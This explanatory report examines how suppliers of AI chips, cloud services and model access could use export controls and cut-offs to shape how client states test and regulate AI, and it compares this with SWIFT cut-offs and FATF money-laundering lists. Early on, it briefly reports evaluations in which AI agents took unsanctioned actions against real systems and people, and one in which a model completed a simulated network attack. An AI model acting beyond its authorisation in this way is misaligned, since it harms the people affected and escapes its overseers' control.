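# Compute exports as leverage over how client states align and regulate AI

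## What is exported, and what a client state decides about AI

In November 2026 the United States agreed to license up to 300,000 advanced AI chips for export to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The deal includes security requirements, such as limits on physical and network access to the chips and identity checks on customers. Can a supplier also use a deal like this to influence how the buyer tests, trains and regulates AI?

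Most countries can't produce advanced AI on their own. Companies in the United States and China supply most of the compute, or processing power, used to train and run AI models. They also build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Almost every other country is therefore a client state, meaning that it relies on another state for advanced compute or models, whether or not it obeys that state. Many clients are middle powers, which have money, markets or regional influence but no frontier developer of their own.

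### What suppliers export

Everything else that is exported runs on chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. US export rules still apply to these chips because they cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Orders are large. A week after the Qatar announcement, for example, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030 (Dow Jones, 2026).

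Chips need a data center, a building with power, cooling and fast connections between thousands of processors. A client state can run its own or invite a foreign company to build and operate one. In Qatar, US companies will operate the data centers that receive up to two-thirds of the licensed chips. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that the United States and China account for about 90 percent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems.

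Many customers rent compute as a cloud service instead of owning chips, and three American companies dominate that market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 percent of the world's business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which draws on data from Synergy Research Group. This figure covers all cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to AI. Market share shifts largely among American companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026) reports that in the third quarter, when the market reached $168 billion, Google's share was up three points from a year earlier and Amazon's was down three. Two more American companies, Anthropic and SpaceX, entered the top ten for the first time.

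The last export is access to the models themselves. The customer sends a request to the developer's servers and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay with the developer. This export is the easiest to take back. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the producing state can withdraw access within days, as the United States showed in June 2026 with an order covering two Anthropic models. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights and nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded.

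### What the client decides

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to behave as its designers or users intend. States also make alignment choices in a broader sense when they decide how AI should behave within their borders and what its makers and users owe the public. A compute supplier could in principle pressure a state over any of these decisions.

Some of these decisions concern testing and safeguards. A government can test models for dangerous abilities itself or require developers to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during these tests, with nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

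A country that trains a national model also has to decide what the model will and won't say about religion, politics or history. China is more a supplier than a client, but it has the clearest rule of this kind. Since August 2023 its regulations have required providers of public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

A state also decides how to regulate AI at home and which international agreements to join. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with a separate tier of obligations for models that carry systemic risk. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and none was African.

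A supplier has less AI regulation to strengthen or weaken abroad than the number of national AI strategies would suggest. Schwab and colleagues reviewed each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty middle-power jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. A supplier would therefore find few enforceable safety rules to weaken and a lot of room to spread new ones.

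It is also unclear how far a client's rules reach. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that middle powers can't constrain frontier developers and should focus on how people deploy AI. A developer might also sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. If customizing a model for each market costs too much, companies that sign the code will follow its terms in other countries too. Either way, a client state has more control over how its own hospitals and ministries use a foreign model than over how the developer trains it.

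### Safety standards and security conditions

Officials tend to describe export conditions with words like "security", "testing" and "trusted". These words cover two different things, and much of the confusion about compute as leverage comes from treating them as one.

A safety standard is a requirement that aims to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a rule that developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Such a rule would apply no matter who owned the chips. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a test of this kind on the Chinese model Kimi K3, using a simulated corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed the full 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, in one of ten attempts.

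A security condition protects the supplier's technology from theft, diversion or use by rivals. One example is the new US rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. To comply, data centers have to check who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's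 measure of chip power. This is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design.

An operator whose customers are all French, for example, can comply with this rule without anyone testing a model. It would still comply if one of those customers trained a model with no safeguards. Conversely, a carefully tested model could run on smuggled chips.

Export controls and AI regulation overlap in purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its export rule partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage, and keeping compute from a hostile laboratory may well prevent harm. But the rule does nothing about an equally dangerous model held by an approved customer.

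In a January rule on chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) required independent third-party testing in the United States to verify the chip's performance specifications. The word "testing" can mislead readers into thinking this is a safety measure.

### How control of a network becomes power

The standard account of why a supplier could set conditions for whole countries comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that the economic networks behind globalization tend to concentrate power. Earlier writers had expected power to spread out as countries traded and communicated more, because each would depend on the others.

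A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A new node is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. In the simplest models, the chance is proportional to the number of existing ties, so small early leads grow into large ones. Ties also concentrate because some services become more useful with each additional user, large providers often have lower costs, and central firms learn more from the business that passes through them. The network ends up with a few hubs. On the internet, about 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents.

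Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, not to give states power. But a business loses a lot by leaving a hub unless many others leave at the same time. A state with authority over the hub can use it in two ways. It can cut others off or threaten to, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer could see everyone.

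To do either, a state needs more than the hub on its territory. It needs legal or physical authority over the hub and institutions that can make the companies involved obey. The internet shows why the institutions matter, because there the United States had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government drew huge amounts of intelligence from American technology and telecommunications companies. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency. But the government did not use the same position to cut other countries off. It had no institution that could force internet companies to do this, and several administrations believed that open networks served American interests better.

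### Where compute fits

The United States has the legal tools to control compute that it lacked for the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse a license, and it can move quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the bureau cited a 2018 law to impose the November rule without advance notice or public comment. The same rule added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that buyers there were unusually likely to pass the chips on. There is also some panopticon effect, because data centers have to find out who owns their customers, and American companies in those five countries are exempt from the license requirement only if the seller reports the transaction.

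Cloud services and model access fit the theory best. Every request goes through the supplier's servers, much as every payment message goes through a financial network, so whoever controls the servers can block the next request. A chip, by contrast, keeps working after delivery even if relations between the two governments deteriorate. The supplier can still withhold replacements and the next generation of chips, which is a serious threat in such a fast-moving field, but a slower one. This leverage looks more like ordinary reliance on a single seller, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate and older source of power.

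US officials are trying to narrow this gap by law. Under the November rule, a data center that starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale after receiving its chips may need a new license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder who had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That penalty affects later shipments, since the data center already has its earlier chips. The firm also thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable.

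How long this power lasts depends on what alternatives clients have. Farrell and Newman say the oil market has too many sellers for any one state to control, and they expect states that feel threatened to look for ways around a hub. If clients can buy good chips from China or run open-weight models at home, compute will become harder for one state to control, as oil is.

### What the leverage might be for

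Suppliers can use this power over client states in several ways, only some of which concern AI safety. They might spread safety standards, for example by making model testing a condition of a client's next license. They might undercut standards, for example by getting a client to soften an AI law to keep its chips or avoid a tariff. Or they might use their leverage for other ends and leave the client's AI rules alone.

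The United States also uses export controls for purposes other than influencing how client states align and regulate AI. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions and a worse position in its export control system. This puts pressure on how those countries govern, but the aim is to keep chips away from Chinese companies. Export decisions can also serve diplomacy. In July 2026, Washington made it easier to export Nvidia chips and military equipment to the United Arab Emirates, a decision Freifeld (2026) linked to the country's growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

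The terms of a deal are not enough to tell these uses apart. A client that adopts a safety rule after signing may have wanted it anyway, and one that shelves a law may have done so under pressure from its own industry. The most convincing evidence would be a demand from the supplier followed by a change the client had resisted. The Qatar agreement, judging by its published terms, looks like leverage for other ends. The U.S. Department of Commerce mentions access controls, customer checks, trade surpluses and American technological leadership, but does not mention testing any AI model.

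## How imported compute becomes dependence

A supplier's leverage depends on what it can withhold and how soon the loss would affect the client. If the United States stopped supplying a country, some services there would fail the same day, while chips already in the country could run for years. The times given here are rough, and a client can lengthen most of them by preparing.

### From hours to years

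A client can lose access to a frontier model within hours, because the developer only has to stop answering the client's requests. The client keeps its data and the software it built around the model, but that software stops working. This happened to businesses in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the law required the withdrawal and the provider could not fix it.

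A client can switch to another developer's model fairly easily by redirecting its requests and checking that the new model works as well. But if the new developer is also American, it is subject to the same government. To escape US government control, the client needs a model from another country or an open-weight model, and it can only run an open-weight model if it has compute.

Losing a cloud service harms a client within days. The provider controls the machines, the customer accounts and the software that manages both, so it can lock an account as fast as a developer can block a model. A client with backups and some machines of its own can still keep essential work going for a while. Microsoft's Azure Local product helps with this. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that it can run disconnected for a period for certain types of work (House of Commons Business and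 Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Cloud customers can also depend on foreign data centers even when their provider has one nearby. Milward said that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, offers around 10,000 AI services, about 1,800 of them from within the UK. To leave a provider, a client has to copy out its data while the account still works, find another provider with free capacity, and rewrite any software that uses the old provider's own tools. This takes a government ministry much longer than a few days.

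A client that owns its data center is safer than one that rents, because it keeps the building, the chips and everything stored there, and nothing stops on the day the supplier leaves. But it still needs security updates, spare parts and drivers (the software that lets chips work with the rest of the system). Without them, over the following months, security holes stay open, the newest models may not run, and technicians start taking parts from some machines to repair others. Switching to a different make of chip is expensive because developers write most AI software for Nvidia's programming tools and would have to rewrite and retest a lot of it. If suppliers built remote controls into chips, as some proposals suggest, owned hardware could stop working as quickly as a rented model.

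New chips are the slowest layer, because the supplier controls only the next generation and the client keeps the chips it already has. Even willing buyers wait a long time for deliveries, and they have few alternatives to American-designed chips, mainly Chinese ones. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and found American-designed chips in every AI project for which it had chip information.

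### What happens when the chips stop coming

Suppose Corvania, an invented country, owns a tenth as much compute as the leading American developer, and its supplier stops all new shipments. Corvania's chips still work, but the developer's compute keeps growing. If the developer's compute doubles every d months, then after t months the ratio of Corvania's compute to the developer's is 2^(-t/d) times what it was at the start.

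Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, a range they take from research published in 2024. At these rates, the cost doubles every 12 months at the slow end and about every 6.6 months at the fast end, and the table uses these two values for d.

| Months after the cut-off | Corvania's compute relative to the frontier, if d = 12 | If d = 6.6 |
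|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 24 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 36 | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Cost stands in for compute here. A dollar usually buys more computing power each year, so compute has probably grown faster than cost. If so, Corvania would fall behind faster than the table shows. Chip failures matter much less. If 5 percent of Corvania's chips failed each year (another invented figure), its position in the slower case would be about 2.3 percent after two years instead of 2.5 percent.

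The harm depends on what Corvania wants to do. Its hospitals can still run the models they ran before the cut-off, and they may get better ones if developers publish more efficient open-weight models that fit on the same chips. But Corvania loses any chance of training a model near the frontier, and it can no longer serve the largest new models to many people. A government that never planned to do either could withstand a long dispute, and even an ambitious one might get through six months without much damage.

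### Who runs the data centers abroad

Many governments have tried to become less dependent by getting companies to build data centers on their soil. Whether that works depends partly on who operates them.

Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory, so a data center in Chile has to follow Chilean law. But a state can also claim authority over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Lawyers call this the nationality principle. If an American company operates the data center in Chile, the US government can send an order to the company's headquarters, and American courts can punish the company if it disobeys. The company can then carry out the order remotely or have its staff in Chile do it.

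The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data on request, wherever the companies store it. These laws give both governments the panopticon effect inside other countries' borders. But the host government can order the same company to withhold the data, so control isn't guaranteed. Richardson and colleagues say the outcome then depends on each government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the two states.

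This legal hold is useful to a supplier because it covers compute already in use, which export controls mostly can't reach. In principle, the supplier could also use it to impose safety standards. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that operators should keep records, verify what AI companies say about their use of compute, and enforce regulations. The US export rule of November 2026 already gives data centers a similar job through its customer checks, though for security rather than safety.

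To estimate how often a foreign government has this kind of leverage, Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They did this in the second and third quarters of 2024 and followed up unclear answers with Google and industry databases. They took their data from the news articles, government announcements and industry reports behind the AI summaries, not from the summaries themselves, and reviewed every entry by hand. The 775 projects they found, some existing and some only planned, are in 123 countries and represent $360 billion of investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud service, but not if it supplied only hardware or money.

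| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country's own company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five of these projects, but theirs tend to be the big ones. Richardson and colleagues traced investment to American or Chinese operators in 39 countries. That investment was all American in 26 of them, all Chinese in eight, and a mix in five.

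These numbers are much less certain than they look. Chip counts were rarely available, so investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, although construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. More than a third of the investment has no known operator. If those projects resemble the others, the American share is about 75 percent, but if local companies run most of them, it stays near 48 percent. The question put to Perplexity may also have favored projects that governments describe as sovereign over ordinary commercial ones. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf chip agreements.

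The paper also estimates that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment, but this includes Chinese companies' data centers inside China. Without them, the figure is about 49 percent. It also estimates that the US government could have legal authority over 76 percent of the world's compute. The researchers took an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and added 48 percent of the remainder (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). But Synergy counted only hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities that the biggest cloud companies use, so the calculation combines percentages for different sets of data centers. Richardson and colleagues rightly call the result an initial estimate.

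### Three cut-offs in 2025

Three incidents in 2025 show how Microsoft responded when someone wanted a customer cut off. Only one of the three customers, a unit of Israel's defense ministry, was part of a state.

The best known case concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. *Life under sanctions* recounts that in May the Associated Press reported Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and added, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's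 president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists.

Microsoft said that it never cut off the court, but it did not dispute that Khan lost his account. It is unclear who switched it off. In February 2026 Milward told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that this was the court's decision, "not Microsoft's". When an MP suggested that Microsoft had to follow the sanction, Milward answered "We did", then said that the court can turn its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. Milward's account is therefore not good evidence that the court made the decision alone.

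It may not have mattered much to the International Criminal Court who cut off access. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* reports that the court plans to replace the Microsoft software on its workstations with OpenDesk, a German alternative, because it fears reprisals from Trump.

In July 2025 the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns a large stake. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara in response. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from software it had paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. Microsoft is an American company, but it does a lot of business in Europe,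 so its home government is not the only one that can put pressure on it.

Microsoft cut off some services in Israel without a government order. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft opened a new review. In September, Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel.

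Of the three, the Israeli case comes closest to a supplier enforcing a standard for how customers use AI. After outside reporting and employee protests, Microsoft applied its own rule against a harmful use, rather than protecting its technology from theft or rivals. It is less clear that the rule changed what the unit did, because the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Azure soon after the August story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

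### When a threat works

Most of the time a supplier would rather threaten a cut-off than carry one out. Suppose that Corvania is planning a law that would make developers test their models before release, and its supplier threatens to stop chip shipments unless it drops the law. Corvania does better by complying if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the supplier acts, L is Corvania's loss after it has found what substitutes it can, and c is the cost of giving in.

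If losing the chips would cost Corvania $8 billion over two years, and it could recover $3 billion with Chinese chips and rented capacity, its net loss, L, is $5 billion. If Corvania thinks the probability, p, that the supplier will act is 20 percent, its expected loss is $1 billion. Dropping the law would cost it $600 million, counting the political embarrassment and the harm the law would have prevented, so Corvania gives in. But if substitutes could recover $6 billion, L would be $2 billion, the expected loss would be $400 million, and Corvania would keep its law. It would also keep the law if substitutes still recovered only $3 billion but p fell to 10 percent, because the expected loss would then be $500 million.

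The same arithmetic applies to a supplier that wants to spread safety standards, and the less a demand costs to meet, the less believable the threat has to be. If the supplier demanded a testing law that cost Corvania only $100 million, a 2 percent chance of losing the chips would make Corvania indifferent between complying and refusing, and any higher chance would persuade it to comply.

The value of p depends on the supplier's incentives, because a self-interested supplier will act only if it gains more than it loses. Suppose that cutting off Corvania would cost the supplier $3 billion in sales, plus another $1 billion as nervous customers elsewhere start buying from its rivals. If the supplier values the end of Corvania's law, and the lesson to other countries, at $1.5 billion, its threat to do so would be a bluff. If Corvania works this out, p falls close to zero and the threat fails,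 however much the chips are worth. The supplier could threaten something cheaper, such as delaying one shipment, but this would also hurt Corvania less.

Real suppliers do face such costs. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American AI companies need the Gulf states' energy and capital while the Gulf states need American technology. A cut-off there would hurt both sides, though not equally. Milward made a similar point about Microsoft when he told the MPs, "If we started willingly cutting off our customers, we would not have a business". But that applies only to cut-offs Microsoft chooses. A government could order one, and it might care less about Microsoft's sales than Microsoft does.

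When the US government sanctioned the entire ICC in October 2026, it mostly refrained from using the court's dependence on American software as leverage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Cutting off the court's software would have been one of the fastest ways to do that. Yet on the same day the Treasury issued a license for telecommunications and enterprise software, one of four exemptions listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. The software license has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic and security interests.

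This fits the idea that a supplier holds back when acting would harm its own interests too much, although the government didn't say which interests it had in mind. The government also kept a demand in place. Another of the licenses lets the court keep operating for 180 days, which the State Department said would give member countries time to make progress on American concerns. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes this as a six-month ultimatum.

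The simple condition assumes that a client that complies is safe. If Corvania drops its law but still faces a 15 percent chance of a cut-off over something else, it has only lowered its risk from 20 to 15 percent. It has given up $600 million to avoid an expected loss of $250 million, so it should have refused. A supplier therefore has to convince clients that it will cut them off if they refuse and won't if they comply. The second promise is hard to make believable, even to friends. Woodward and Rogoyski point to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia and China built up their own systems at great expense, and so did Europe, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

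## Payment cut-offs and money-laundering lists in finance

Governments have used control over payments as leverage for much longer than they have used control over compute. Sometimes they cut a country's banks off from international payments to force a change of policy. They have also relied on countries' fear of losing foreign banks' business to spread common rules against money laundering. Cut-offs have rarely made a government give up something it cared a lot about, but nearly every country has adopted the money-laundering rules, at least on paper.

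### How a dollar payment works

Suppose a Turkish manufacturer owes a Korean supplier $1 million. The manufacturer's bank instructs a bank in New York, where it keeps a dollar account, to make the payment. The New York bank takes $1 million out of that account and pays it to the American bank where the supplier's bank keeps its dollars. This exchange between American banks is called dollar clearing. If the US Treasury forbids dealings with the Turkish bank, the New York bank has to refuse the payment, even though neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

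SWIFT, a cooperative of banks headquartered near Brussels, gives banks a secure way to send each other payment instructions and verify who sent them. It doesn't hold or move the money itself. According to Farrell and Newman, the bank now called Citibank built its own messaging system in the 1970s, and a group of European banks and American competitors set up SWIFT to avoid depending on it. By 2016, SWIFT was carrying more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. A bank without SWIFT can still send instructions by telephone or email, but these are slower and easier to forge, and many foreign banks won't act on them.

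In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records, which show who pays whom around the world. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury decided that it could legally order SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years it secretly supplied data that American officials used to trace terrorist networks, an example of the panopticon effect. European politicians protested when they found out, but Farrell and Newman say the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved as long as Washington shared what it learned. The program didn't require any country to change its laws, so it met much less resistance than coercing a government would have.

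### Iran gets cut off twice

The campaign to disconnect Iran's banks from SWIFT began outside government. In January 2012, United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group started by prominent American diplomats, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using its system to finance a nuclear weapons program. Days later, a US Senate committee approved language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT. In March, the European Union banned messaging services for the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure, but they also think the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition.

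In July 2015, Iran agreed to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 percent and to enrich only to a low level for 15 years. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions, including the SWIFT ban. Iran's concession was the biggest to follow any of these cut-offs, and people still argue about how much the sanctions contributed to it.

Iran clearly wanted to regain access to SWIFT. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made lifting the ban a top priority, and he said during the talks that the deal would be "made or broken" on whether the United States wanted to lift sanctions. But that doesn't show that the ban caused the deal, because its effect is almost impossible to separate from that of other sanctions. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States was penalizing foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. In 2013 Iranians elected a president,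 Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. The United States also accepted that Iran could keep enriching some uranium on its own soil. And Iran installed thousands more centrifuges while the sanctions were tightening, so the pressure didn't simply wear down its nuclear program. The sanctions probably gave Iran a strong reason to negotiate, but it might not have signed without the American concession on enrichment.

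President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The EU had helped the United States cut off Iran's banks six years earlier, but this time it wanted them to stay connected. SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions after the United States threatened to sanction it, though SWIFT said that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The United States was therefore able to get Iranian banks cut off despite European opposition.

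It could do this largely because of secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties who deal with the target. Ordinary sanctions forbid American companies to trade with Iran, while under secondary sanctions a French or Japanese company that trades with Iran may lose access to American banks and customers. As Farrell and Newman point out, many of the 2018 penalties fell on foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but French companies complied. The oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran, after explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing.

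Iran made no new deal. It kept to the limits for about a year, began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Its leaders had reason to doubt that another concession would bring lasting relief, since they had made one and lost the benefits within three years. As the previous section explained, a threat works only if the client believes that compliance will make it safe.

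Private companies make that promise even harder to keep. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said at UCLA's Burkle Center that many companies were unwilling to return to Iran even after governments eased the sanctions. A government that lifts a ban still can't order banks to take on customers the banks consider risky.

### Russia in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned SWIFT from serving seven Russian banks. The United States and its allies also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The EU at first spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European countries were paying for Russian gas and oil through them and it did not want to cut off its own energy supply. The banks that mattered most to Russia therefore kept their access the longest, and the EU did not add Sberbank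 to the ban until June.

Russia's army was still fighting in Ukraine three years after the cut-off. Its economy shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022 and grew the next year. In her talk at the Burkle Center, Morse argued that cutting off the banks imposed a much bigger penalty than regular sanctions but did not end the war or change what President Putin did. She also noted that around 1,000 companies had left Russia or gone further than the sanctions required, partly because shareholders and consumers didn't want them to stay. As with Iran, this adds to the pressure but will make it harder to offer Russia a way back.

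Iran and Russia lost a great deal, but their governments would have had to give up a nuclear program or a war to get it back, which is a very large concession in the previous section's bargaining condition. Much weaker threats might work when a government asks for a smaller concession, such as a new law on money laundering.

### How the money-laundering lists work

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can spend them. It later took on terrorist financing. FATF has 39 members and cannot make binding law, but most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. Of the rules in this section, FATF's standards most resemble an AI safety standard, because they aim to prevent a harm no matter whose money is involved.

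FATF sends teams of experts to examine each country. They grade its laws on a scale from compliant to non-compliant and rate how well the laws work in practice. A country with too many failing grades becomes eligible for listing. It gets time to fix the problems, and FATF names it publicly if it doesn't make enough progress. Most of these countries go on what outsiders call the grey list. They agree to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF sends another team to check the results before it removes them. When Kenya joined the list in February 2024, its plan included licensing crypto-asset companies and putting an authority in charge of collecting information on who really owns companies.

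FATF keeps a harsher list, usually called the blacklist, for the most serious cases. As of 2020, it had asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020).

The grey list carries no formal penalty. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2024) does not call for banks to apply extra checks to the countries on it, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. But regulators require banks to check who their customers are and to look harder at the risky ones, without saying exactly who counts as risky, and mistakes can lead to large fines. Morse told the Burkle Center that fines for failures of this kind came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and that Standard Chartered had paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. A customer's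 country is one of the easiest warning signs to put into a bank's risk model, and the list is a ready-made measure from a credible source.

When a country joins the list, a bank in London may ask for more documents, hold payments for longer or charge more. It may also close a small local bank's account if it decides the business isn't worth the trouble. Local banks and the companies that send migrants' earnings home then have trouble doing business, so they press their government to meet FATF's demands. Morse found that companies handling money from Filipinos abroad became important supporters of reform in the Philippines. FATF doesn't have to punish anyone itself, because banks create this pressure when they act to protect themselves.

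### Did the lists change the law?

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) compares how listed and unlisted countries changed their laws in the years after FATF began its current system in 2010. She argues that listing significantly increased the number of countries that criminalize terrorist financing, because international banks moved resources out of listed countries, which made it costly for their governments to keep ignoring the rules.

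In 2009, about 20 countries had strong laws on terrorist financing, and by 2015 more than 100 did. None of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law in 2009, while about 20 percent of those it never listed did, but the listed countries soon overtook the others. Morse estimates that a listed country was almost certain to have a strong law after 60 months, while an unlisted country had about a 25 percent chance. She told the Burkle Center that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such laws.

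Eight times 25 percent is more than 100 percent, but these two figures are consistent if "eight times" refers to the rate at which countries adopt laws at any given moment. An unlisted country has a 75 percent chance of still lacking a strong law after 60 months. At eight times the rate, that chance falls to 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, so roughly 90 percent of listed countries would have adopted one by then.

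The difference is large, but FATF didn't choose countries at random. It listed those with the worst laws, told them exactly what to fix, and required those fixes before removing them from the list. Unlisted countries had less to fix on average and no deadlines, so some of the gap may come from FATF's instructions and attention rather than from fear of how banks would react. Still, Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries. Morse also found that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, as they would if they were worried about losing business.

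### Did the banks really leave?

The disputed part of Morse's argument is that money left the listed countries. She found that being on a list reduced cross-border bank liabilities, which are mainly deposits and debt. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran this analysis and found that the original model excluded any observation with a missing value for a control variable. This cut the data from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10.

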